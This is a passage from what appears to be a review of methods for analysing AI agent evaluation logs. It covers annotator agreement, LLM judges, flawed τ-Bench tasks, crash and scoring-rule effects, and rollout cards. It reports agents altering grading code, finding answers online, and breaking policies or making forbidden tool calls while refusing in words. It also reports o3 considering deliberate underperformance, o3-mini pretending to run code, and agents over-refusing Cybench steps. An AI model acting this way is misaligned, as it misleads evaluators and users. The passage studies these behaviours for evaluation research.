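In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong directory. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version control program reported that there was no repository there. Anyone classifying failures by the last error message would have attributed this one to version control. Such delays were typical. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

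Finding the decisive error takes judgement, so readers need to know how the annotators worked and how often they agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each log and cited evidence. Two people then independently read the whole log, checked the evidence and chose the final labels, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

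$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label at their usual rate. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of people who judged whether an agent had succeeded at a phone task agreed 88.4% of the time. About half the rollouts were successes, so they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, and kappa works out at roughly 0.77. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a language model and human annotators agreed on 88.0% of their decisions about errors in agents' logs, but kappa was only 0.54. They had to say whether each of 17 kinds of error was present, and the answer was usually no, so they would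 have agreed about 74% of the time by chance.

Zhao and colleagues' kappa is high, but both annotators started from the same draft by Claude. If the draft led them to choose the same label, they would agree more often without being more accurate. Agreement is often lower in other studies. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), kappa began at about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because the category boundaries were ambiguous. A second person, who trained on separate examples and did not see the earlier labels, later reached 0.61 to 0.79. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two language models labelled failures in six environments, and their kappa for failure type ranged from 0.23 to 0.64.

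Error categories also differ from paper to paper. Albayaydh and colleagues found more than sixty across 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters. Percentages from two papers are therefore rarely comparable, even if both report "planning errors".

The results of an error analysis also depend on which rollouts it includes. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 rollouts that ended abnormally, mainly because of infrastructure or harness problems. Their 8.8% figure for environmental obstacles therefore covers only rollouts that ran to completion and understates how often the environment stops an agent.

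A good breakdown is still useful to developers. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) built a tool that finds common errors in logs and suggests fixes. When they added the fixes to their agents, performance improved by up to 8–10% on their own measures of progress.

But examining only failed rollouts isn't enough to tell which errors are fatal. In Zhao and colleagues' data, 71% of the successful rollouts also contained at least one error, from which the agent recovered. Of the agents that succeeded, 92% responded to at least one warning sign in time, compared with 37% of those that failed.

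### What people infer from a pass

Kirgis and colleagues make the broadest case for reading logs. They argue that outcomes alone cannot show that a score reflects ability, that the ability is useful in real work, or that the agent is safe to deploy. They read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from evaluation groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

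A score can overstate an agent's ability. Cybench, for example, is a set of hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. Some agents found the strings in solutions that people had published online, which takes some skill but not the skill Cybench tests.

A score can also understate ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench, in which a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and learn the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made all the right changes to the database. The other flights cost $402 and $306, and it correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it because the answer key required the reply to contain "1628".

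Even an accurate measure of ability may not predict usefulness. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests, many because the code was poor or ignored the project's conventions. On web-browsing benchmarks, pop-ups and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block bots) stop agents that could otherwise do the task.

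An agent can also pass a task while behaving in ways that would cause harm in real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written safety policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. An agent that skips a required confirmation still passes if it guesses correctly what the user wanted, but the same habit could delete someone's work the next time.

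### Turning logs into evidence

Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing a target before the analysis, because the target determines how much proof is needed. To show that an agent sometimes deletes databases, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed incidents. A person can check each suspected case, so it is better to flag too many than too few. To show that a habit makes agents more successful, the evaluator has to limit both false alarms and missed cases.

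The evaluator then checks that the logs are complete enough for the purpose. Nobody can tell whether an agent broke a rule without seeing the rules. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a log and asked whether the rollout could still succeed. Given only the task's name, it identified 18.2% of the rollouts that could not, and adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. Among those where the agent had neglected a requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision as well, since the grader may have made the error.

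The evaluator next writes a rubric, a procedure for deciding whether a log shows the behaviour in question. The evaluator starts with a broad question, reads examples and gradually replaces the question with precise conditions. In Kirgis and colleagues' rubric for finding flawed tasks in τ-Bench, an LLM judge first checks whether the rollout failed, whether the agent kept to the airline's written policy and whether it reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If all three are true, the judge checks whether the answer key conflicts with the policy or the database, or whether the instructions were ambiguous. The judge has to cite passages from the log.

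People then label some of the same logs, preferably ones that played no part in writing the rubric. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that people confirm, and recall is the share of real cases that the judge finds. High accuracy can still mean low precision when the behaviour is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 20 of 1,000 rollouts, and a judge catches 95% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest rollouts. It flags 19 cheats and 49 honest rollouts, so its precision is only 28%. Publishing all 68 as cheating would overstate the problem more than threefold. If validation has measured the judge's errors, a standard formula corrects the estimate:

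$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Here $q$ is the share of rollouts that the judge flags, $s$ is its recall, and $f$ is the share of honest rollouts that it flags. In the example, $(0.068 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05)$ gives the true rate of 2%.

Finally, the evaluator compares the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all the cheating happened in rollouts that failed anyway, it hardly affected the score. To check whether a behaviour is associated with success, the evaluator can divide the success rate of rollouts that show it by the success rate of those that don't. Kirgis and colleagues advise adjusting for the task and the model, and avoiding causal claims without an experiment.

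*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. It compared agents' actions on τ-Bench with reference solutions. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. The paper treats this as evidence that agents fail mainly because of a small number of risky steps. But τ-Bench grades the final state of the database, so a wrong change fails the task almost by definition, while an unnecessary lookup can't alter the database. Grading this way is sensible for real customer service, where changes also cause the damage, but it accounts for much of the statistical result.

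### The UK AI Security Institute's seven steps

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), led by the UK AI Security Institute, is a more practical guide. Its steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs in a database, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner (an automated search, by keyword or LLM), validate it and use the results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contributed to the guide, describes using such tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

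Dubois and colleagues' method differs from Kirgis and colleagues' mainly in its emphasis on reading logs by hand before settling on a precise question. They suggest reading logs from tasks with mixed results across repeated attempts, rollouts that nearly reached a limit, and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also recommend reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut.

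Their worked example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench. In the logs, they saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous" or stop halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals because models phrased them differently, so they had an LLM judge sort each log into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 labelled logs, the judge nearly always identified correctly whether the agent had refused, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.998.

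The example also shows how hard it is to follow good advice. One researcher supplied the human labels. After reviewing the results, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal and tested it on the same logs, so any improvement is weak evidence that the new definition would do better on new logs. The wider definition covers agents that give up and claim that a task is unsolvable. If the task really is broken, the agent is right, and the judge will count a benchmark fault as a model failure. The team had also removed incomplete rollouts beforehand, where environment faults are most likely to appear.

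### Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on all 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the final database matches the answer key and the agent's messages contain all the required information. The 13 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all well behind today's best.

The team first looked for tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents were relatively more likely to fail. They used these to write the rubric, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then applied. People checked the results and judged that 25 of the 50 tasks had a flaw. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 (the probability that five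 attempts at a task all succeed) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The average rose from 20.8% on all 50 tasks to 40.0% on the half that remained, so the 25 excluded tasks averaged only 1.6%. The abstract describes the rise as capability that the benchmark had failed to bring out, but removing tasks with scores that low doubles the average whether they are flawed or merely very hard. The search was likely to find such tasks because it began with those that nearly every agent failed.

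The near-zero scores could also result from wrong answer keys. The case for excluding the tasks depends on what is wrong with each one, and the evidence of specific errors is good. In one task, the policy allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer doesn't want to do either, but the answer key has the agent send a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

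Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their analysis that Cuadron and colleagues had already audited the same benchmark. The table compares Kirgis and colleagues' review with three others. The kappas are calculated here from the published counts.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Of these, flagged by Kirgis's team | Agreement on all 50 tasks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 24 | 20 | 82% | 0.64 |
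| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 80% | 0.60 |

If an evaluator excluded only the 20 tasks that both human teams judged flawed, the average pass^5 would be between 33% and 35%, because the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues excluded contributed almost nothing to the total. The effect is therefore large even under this stricter standard. Sierra, the company behind τ-Bench, has also acknowledged problems. In its announcement of *𝜏³-Bench*, it reported fixing incorrect expected actions and ambiguous tasks. Many of the fixes came from outside audits, including one by Amazon.

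Still, the 40% average covers only the tasks that remain, so it doesn't show how the agents would do on the other 25 if someone repaired them. Those tasks might be harder than average even without their flaws. If agents solved them half as consistently as the rest, the score on all 50 would be 30%. Cuadron and colleagues repaired the tasks instead of excluding them, which makes it possible to measure how agents do on them.

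The rubric was also applied only to failed rollouts, so it could find good work wrongly marked as a failure but not bad work wrongly marked as a success. Its corrections could therefore only raise the estimate of ability. The simulated customer can cause both kinds of error. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-Bench to Southeast Asian languages, includes an error review that separates customer mistakes that hindered the agent from those that helped it, such as giving away information that makes the task too easy. A search for inflated scores would need to cover the mistakes that helped the agent as closely as those that hindered it.

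### Agents that give in to customers

Kirgis and colleagues also asked whether agents with similar scores behave similarly with difficult customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. They used an LLM judge to find rollouts in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

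Most of these rollouts probably failed the grader too, because an improper refund changes the database. But the score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, and an airline would much rather have an agent that sometimes fails to complete a legitimate booking than one that gives refunds to anyone who insists.

The result is suggestive, but it rests on only 65 rollouts per agent, five for each of 13 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues compared their judge for flawed tasks with human labels, but they report no precision or recall for their persuasion judge. *Lost in Simulation* also argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. An airline choosing between two agents would need to run its own, larger test.

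### Would better benchmarks or better outcome checks be enough?

Many of these problems are faults in the benchmark. For faulty answer keys, it is largely right that developers should build better benchmarks instead of examining logs. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and corrected 101 before including them. It also had a person complete selected tasks that every model had failed, which showed that those tasks were possible. A similar review of τ-Bench would probably have caught many of its errors.

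Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. This is convincing for cheating, because agents have altered the code that grades them, and a review of the tasks before release wouldn't reveal this. Evaluators therefore need to keep reading logs as new agents come out, even if they check each answer key only once. Reading logs is also one way to improve a benchmark, as the repairs to τ-Bench show.

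Another objection is that evaluators shouldn't mark an agent down for reaching the right result by an unexpected route, and that separate tests can deal with safety. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a score is meant as a forecast, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the scaffold or environment. They also point out that some risks don't show up in the outcome. OpenAI's o3, for example, once considered deliberately underperforming on a test but then answered honestly, so its answer was the same as if it had never considered it.

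The case for judging an agent's method as well as its answer is strongest where the method has consequences of its own, such as an unauthorised purchase, and weaker where evaluators simply prefer one way of working. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) scored research agents on whether they followed a recommended procedure. On a question about Formula 1 results, GPT-4.1 got the right answer but scored 84 out of 100 for procedure because it added up the points without running code. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong. For most users, GPT-4.1 did the better job. The checklist was more useful for o3-mini, which scored 25. It had skipped the search for the race calendar, settled on the wrong race and pretended to run code.

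Some of Kirgis and colleagues' examples also need a better check of the outcome rather than log analysis. A maintainer can tell from the patch that code is unreadable. To measure how agents respond to pressure, a dedicated test with many persistent customers would be better than 13 tasks from a general benchmark. Logs are most useful for discovering that such a test is needed.

### Can LLM judges be trusted with logs?

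People can't read every log from a large evaluation, so log analysis depends on LLM judges. Someone then has to evaluate the judges, which brings back the problem log analysis was supposed to solve. Judging also costs money that could pay for more rollouts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that having a judge read a log a few times costs less than running the agent again.

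Analyzing logs is cheaper than running the agent again only if evaluators limit how many times they read each log. The 50-step rollout priced in the section on costs produces a log of about 110,000 tokens. At Gemini 4 Neon's standard price for uncached input, one reading costs about $0.33, compared with $1.13 for the rollout, so three or four readings cost about as much as another rollout. Evaluators can keep the cost well below that of a second run by refining a rubric on a sample of logs and then applying it once to the rest.

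Accuracy is a more serious concern. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had an LLM judge assess 2,160 rollouts on τ²-Bench. When given the same log twice, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2% of rollouts. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether the judge or the grader was wrong, because the benchmark contains errors. But two people also labelled 120 of the rollouts and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade. In one, the agent cancelled a booking when it should have refused, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, whether or not it was given the policy document.

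A stronger model passed 6 of the 11. When given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct rollouts. A simple rule did as well as any of the judges. It fails the agent for changing the database when it shouldn't have, or for leaving it alone when a change was required. The rule caught all 11, but it requires advance information about whether a task calls for a change, which is available in benchmarks but usually not in real customer service.

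Judges do better with narrow questions. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phones, a judge decided whether an agent had met each item on a detailed list and agreed with people on 95.7% of items (kappa 0.89). Gritta and colleagues' judges answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had used a search tool, and matched human labels 94–99% of the time on 20 tasks. By contrast, in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a model assigned each step a label such as planning, reasoning or retrieval. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.14 for reasoning, 0.22 for planning and 0.43 for retrieval, though this check covered only eight rollouts.

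Kirgis and colleagues' claim that reading is easier than acting is therefore plausible for well-defined behaviours, but it doesn't extend to every question people ask about a log. If they had relied on GPT-5 alone, without a human check, they would have thrown out 12 tasks that they considered sound. They also checked the tasks after the judges had flagged them, so the reference labels weren't fully independent of the judges, and the judges' recall (92% for GPT-5 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5) may be overstated.

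Human labels also have limits. In *AlphaDiana*, the model agreed with the two annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. When people disagree that much about what went wrong, the remedy is a clearer definition of the error or a category for unclear cases, not a better judge.

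## Failed runs and scoring rules that change the number

People can agree on what happened in every rollout and still calculate different scores. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. It solves 46 and fails 46, and the other 8 attempts end in technical errors, such as a container failing to start. The score is 46% (46/100) if the evaluator counts those 8 as failures and 50% (46/92) if the evaluator excludes them.

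Both choices involve a guess about the eight missing results. Counting them as failures assumes that the agent would have solved none of those tasks, and dropping them assumes that it would have solved half, as it did with the rest. If it had solved all eight, the score would have been 54%. A reader can work out this range from the three counts, but can't tell from "50%" alone that any results are missing.

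If runs crash on $E$ of $N$ tasks, dropping those tasks instead of counting them as failures raises the score by $r'E/N$, where $r'$ is the score on the remaining tasks. The increase is therefore larger for stronger agents. With 8 crashes in 100 tasks, an agent that solves 90% of the remaining tasks gains 7.2 percentage points, while one that solves 10% gains 0.8.

### Who caused the failure

A sensible rule depends on whether the agent or the grader caused the failure. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes this distinction. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts an answer in an unreadable format as wrong, because the agent produced it, but gives the attempt no score if an LLM judge returns an unreadable verdict, because the grader caused the failure.

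The policy includes an example with four attempts: one correct, one incorrect, one that ends in an error and one with an unreadable verdict. If the evaluator lets the run continue after the error, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. An optional setting grades the work the agent did before the error. If that work is wrong, the accuracy becomes 1/3.

Rerunning crashed rollouts works well when the cause has nothing to do with the agent. But UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that retries can bias the results when a bug in the agent caused the crash, because the tasks that trigger the bug get extra attempts. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, and half of its failures are crashes. If the harness retries every crash once, the expected score rises to 62.5%.

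Time limits are the most common case. *Terminal Bench 2.0* (simonw, 2026) analysed 10,947 rollouts from 27 submissions to the benchmark of that name. Errors occurred in 1,718 rollouts, and in 93% of those the agent had run out of time. The table shows five of the submissions, each with 445 rollouts, under three scoring rules. The percentages in the first and last columns are calculated here from the published counts.

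| Agent | Errors count as failures | Published average | Errors dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droid, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| Terminus-KIRA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| Simple-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 74.6% | 75.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminus-KIRA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| Crux, Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1% | 67.0% | 73.3% |

The last column drops rollouts that ended in an error, except those that passed anyway, which can happen when an agent finishes the work before its time runs out. Under this rule, Simple-Codex moves into first place and Droid falls from first to fourth among the 27 submissions. The rule is bad for this benchmark because it rewards slowness by removing an agent's slowest failures.

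The middle column gives the averages in simonw's analysis. For Crux, 272 passes and an average of 67.0% imply a denominator of 406, not 445. The calculation seems to have left out rollouts that never received a grade, probably because database software skips missing values when it computes an average. Crux had more non-timeout errors than any other submission, and the omission raises its score by six points and moves it from 16th place to 10th. The omission could have been accidental, and readers can detect it only because simonw published the counts next to the averages.

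Evaluators also exclude tasks before a run starts, as Epoch AI does with 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This is less worrying than dropping crashes afterwards, because the same list applies to every agent tested. Epoch AI calculates that the exclusions would lower GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every remaining task and none of the excluded ones. That is unlikely, since models on that leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once.

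### An audit of 50 repositories

In April 2026, Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 public repositories that calculate benchmark scores or training metrics. They checked what each program does when a model call fails, a grader returns nonsense or a rollout stops halfway. They found that none of the 50 shows the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts beside the headline score.

| What happens to failures | Entries |
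|---|---|
| The program absorbs them into the score | 11 |
| The program drops them without a visible count | 31 |
| The program logs them, but not beside the score | 9 |
| The program shows them beside the score | 0 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository, OpenAI's simple-evals, handles failures differently in different tests and appears twice.

Benchmark code can change a score through the way it handles failures. WebArena's harness logs an unexpected error, moves on to the next task and averages over only the tasks that reached scoring. SWE-agent deletes a task from its submission file if the rollout stops early, for instance because it hit the cost limit. MT-Bench, a chatbot test, records an unreadable verdict from the LLM judge as a score of −1, then removes every −1 before averaging. Some training software turns an error in the grading code into a reward of zero, so the model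 learns from a failure it didn't cause.

The categories are rough. The coding tool aider is among the 31 entries classified as dropping failures, but its benchmark code keeps crashed tasks in the denominator as unsolved. This hides the number of crashes but doesn't inflate the score. The sample also extends beyond agent benchmarks to 15 training frameworks and 13 general evaluation libraries and leaderboards, some of them for question-and-answer tests. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories deliberately to cover these types of software, so the percentages don't describe evaluation software in general.

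"None" also depends on what counts as reported beside the score. SWE-bench's harness now lists its failure counts in the same summary as the number of tasks resolved, and likely infrastructure failures stay in the total. Inspect now stores the numbers of scored and unscored samples with each result, but these can mislead when an agent attempts a task more than once. UK AISI notes that, by default, a task with one correct attempt and one unreadable verdict averages to a full success, and the summary counts nothing as unscored.

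After each run, NVIDIA's Gym software prints how many of the expected rollouts failed, according to its *Rollout Health Checks*. It also flags rollouts that received a score despite a failure, such as one scored zero after the agent's harness crashed. But it sets no limit on failures by default, so a run with many of them can still count as healthy.

### Thirty-seven discrepancies

The same paper lists 37 cases in which two programs or reports give different figures for what should be the same quantity. Of these, 22 concern task success, 9 concern cost or tokens, and 6 concern time.

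A well-known example comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that predates today's agents. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with the evaluation code of MMLU's creators and 48.8% with another popular harness. The model's weights were identical, but the two programs phrased the prompts and extracted the answers differently.

The repository for the computer-use benchmark OSWorld contains two scripts that run the same task but time it differently. One has a built-in wait of at least 30 seconds and also includes the 5 to 15 seconds that the virtual machine takes to start. Anyone comparing times from the two scripts would think that one agent was much slower.

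The token discrepancies are the most useful part of the catalogue for people who run agents, because agents reread so much cached text. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, includes cached tokens in the input total, while Anthropic reports them separately. A program that adds cached tokens to an OpenTelemetry total therefore counts them twice. In one request, this error raised the reported count from 130,213 tokens to 260,421.

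Other programs made different mistakes with cached tokens. LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many providers, estimated the cost of one workload at $0.091 when Anthropic charged $0.054. Inspect recorded cached tokens and their discount, but seven other harnesses did not read the cache figures. For the 50-step rollout priced earlier, ignoring the discount would overstate the cost about eightfold.

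Scaffolds also differ in how they count the cost of retries. When a model call fails and is repeated, SWE-agent adds up the cost of every attempt, while mini-SWE-agent counts only the last. On tasks with retries, the difference is 30% to 100%. The higher figure is correct if the provider charges for failed calls, though Masters and colleagues call it an overstatement.

Some cost figures are missing data recorded as zero. Aider's three leaderboards list Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $0, $8.46 and $14.41. The costs should differ because each leaderboard uses a different set of exercises, but running a paid model can't cost $0. simonw found a Terminal-Bench submission with 236 successful rollouts and a total cost of zero. Epoch AI also had to fix a bug that miscounted the reasoning tokens of Google's models. A cost table should leave a cell empty when the cost is unknown.

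The catalogue is weaker evidence about agents' success rates. Of the 22 discrepancies in task success, 14 come from question-and-answer tests such as MMLU and MATH. The other eight come from SWE-bench and compare different agents. One is a 15.6-point gap between SWE-agent and Agentless, which both used GPT-4o. The paper classifies this as the same output scored twice, but the two scaffolds wrote different patches, which account for most of the gap. The paper classifies only five of the 37 cases, including this one, as comparing two treatments of the same output. The other four all concern tokens or cost.

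One of the timing cases has a similar problem. Two training programs took 1,657 and 5,189 seconds to do the same job on the same hardware. This seems to be a real difference in speed rather than a disagreement about when to start timing.

### Grading the same work twice

A better test keeps the agents' work fixed and changes only the scoring rule. Masters and colleagues did this with public archives of answers, patches and logs.

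| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | Evaluation code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the program extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Matching rule or LLM judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing patches count as failures | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
| τ-bench | Final database or list of tool calls | 16.9 points |
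| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | Definition of a pass | 20.9 points |

The SWE-bench result most resembles the example of the eight crashes. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Counting these as failures puts Agentless 15.6 points ahead, while scoring only the submitted patches reduces its lead to 13.3. Those figures imply that SWE-agent's score rises from about 23% to 26%, while Agentless's hardly changes. The ranking stays the same, but a change of 2.3 points would be enough to reverse many narrower leads on a leaderboard.

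On τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking depending on whether the grader checked the final state of the database or compared the agent's tool calls with a reference list. Both models are now obsolete, but the problem could affect any pair of agents with different working styles. Comparing tool calls is the worse method, because an agent that makes one harmless extra lookup can fail even if it did everything the customer asked.

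The largest change comes from MLE-Bench, where agents enter old competitions from the website Kaggle. They passed 34.2% of the time if a pass meant beating the median entrant, and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. Both percentages are correct, but quoting either as "the MLE-Bench score" without the definition can mislead readers, as can comparing one team's medal rate with another's above-median rate.

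Masters and colleagues conclude that scoring rules matter more as evaluations become more complex, but their results don't establish this. They changed small details on the simple tests and the definition of success on the complex ones, and changing the definition of success could also change scores a great deal on a simple test. The conclusion is still plausible, because a harness for long tasks has to make more decisions about what to count.

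### What a rollout card contains

The remedy they propose is the rollout card, one of several suggested formats for reporting agent results. Despite the name, it is a folder of files, and it has three main parts:

- The record covers each rollout from start to finish: the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, the environment's responses, the files produced, the timing and the final status. A crash appears as a status in the record, so it doesn't vanish when the program stops.
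- A list of scoring rules identifies the code, version and settings behind every published score.
- A "drops manifest" for each rule states which parts of the record the rule used, and which rollouts or fields it left out. In the example of the eight crashes, the manifest for the 50% score would list the eight excluded rollouts.

The card also lists what the publisher has withheld for privacy or licensing reasons. Software can fill in some of the manifest by logging which fields the scoring code reads. The authors have to declare other losses themselves, such as when a summary no longer shows the order of events.

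The team released 21 of these collections, but only 11 contain full logs of multi-step attempts. Storage is rarely an obstacle. The τ-bench collection has 1,980 rollouts and takes up about 180 megabytes, or 91 kilobytes per rollout. The largest collection whose size the paper lists, from the multi-agent benchmark MAESTRO, takes up about 4 megabytes per rollout.

To show what old records are good for, Masters and colleagues calculated results from four public releases without rerunning any agents. The most striking result concerns GAP, a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. In 4,855 cases the agent's written reply was safe, but in 1,002 of those (20.6%) it made a forbidden tool call anyway. In nearly all of those 1,002 cases, the written reply was a refusal. This result is important for anyone who judges safety by reading replies, but the reanalysis added little to the original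 paper, whose subtitle already states that text safety does not transfer to tool-call safety and whose data file labels both.

In MAESTRO, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run. MAESTRO suggests that failing teams of agents waste effort on coordination. Harder tasks could produce the same pattern, since agents use more tokens on them and fail them more often.

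The third release contains attempts by a system named COPRA to prove mathematical theorems. All 44 one-step attempts succeeded, compared with 27.4% of those that took two or three steps and 7.6% of those that took four to seven. Again, attempts on easy theorems end quickly, so, as Masters and colleagues note, this doesn't show that a longer search is useless.

The comparison in the fourth release is fairer because both runs use the same 20 crossword puzzles. Tree-of-Thought, a search method, scored 0.44 on average when it abandoned unpromising branches and 0.32 when it did not. It also tried fewer distinct actions when it abandoned them, 29 instead of 49. Twenty puzzles are too few to establish how large the benefit is, but the original score alone would not have shown the drop in actions.

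These four examples show that researchers can use stored logs to answer questions nobody asked at the time, at almost no cost. We can't tell from them how often this works, because the team picked them from a wider search. Most of the public releases the team found contained only final outputs.

The same caution applies to the discrepancies and the re-grading. Masters and colleagues looked for cases in which the rule changed the result, and they could re-grade only work archived in enough detail. The change of 20.9 points therefore shows what can happen, but it is not an estimate of the error in a typical published score. The counts of solved, failed, crashed and excluded rollouts are much more informative about a particular score, because they show the most that treating failures differently could change it.

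Rollout cards also can't stop a team from choosing the scoring rule that makes its agent look best, though they let other people try a different one. And they depend on a complete record. If a scaffold deletes crashed tasks before anyone saves the results, as SWE-agent's code did with its submission file, a card built from that file will be missing the same tasks.

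## What audits of benchmark papers find missing

Masters and colleagues audited the code that calculates scores in 50 repositories, while other audits cover the papers that introduce benchmarks. These papers describe the tasks and the grader, and report scores for a few agents to show how hard the tasks are. Later users may copy the layout of a paper's results table, so they can easily leave out whatever it omitted. Several audits have counted how many of these papers report run-level variance, efficiency measures or error analysis, but none has checked for all three. The audits also differ in which papers they cover and what they accept as disclosure.

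### Twelve papers and five fields

Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository without working out which score to cite. The reports used different scaffolds, and one scaffold had changed version in the meantime.

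They then scored twelve well-known papers on how much a reader can learn about the evaluation from the paper and its public repository. Eight of the papers introduce agent benchmarks and date from 2023 and 2024. The other four introduce older tests in which a model gives a single answer: HumanEval and MBPP (short programming problems), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU. Each paper gets 1, 0.5 or 0 in five fields:

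- Benchmark identity covers the version of the benchmark, the tasks used and the version of the grader.
- Harness specification covers the scaffold, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment. Despite its name, this field is mostly about the scaffold.
- Inference settings cover the model, how it chooses tokens, the number of attempts per task and the date of the run.
- Cost requires at least one of token counts, money or elapsed time.
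- Failure breakdown requires named categories, a count for each, and a link from the failures to particular tasks or groups of tasks.

A paper's score is the plain average of the fields that apply to it. The table gives the results for the agent benchmarks, from highest to lowest score, with "full" for 1, "partial" for 0.5 and "none" for 0:

| Benchmark | Score | Identity | Harness | Inference | Cost | Failures |
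|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 0.70 | full | partial | full | none | full |
| WebArena | 0.50 | partial | partial | full | none | partial |
| VisualWebArena | 0.40 | partial | partial | partial | none | partial |
| Mind2Web | 0.40 | partial | partial | partial | none | partial |
| OSWorld | 0.30 | partial | partial | partial | none | none |
| MLE-bench | 0.30 | partial | partial | partial | none | none |
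| SWE-bench | 0.20 | partial | none | partial | none | none |
| GAIA | 0.20 | partial | partial | none | none | none |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.31 |

The four single-answer tests average 0.66. No agent paper gets any credit for cost. None gets full marks for its harness, because none identifies its environment by a digest, a code computed from the contents of a container image that changes whenever the contents do. Several papers give only a tag, a label that the maintainers can later attach to a different image.

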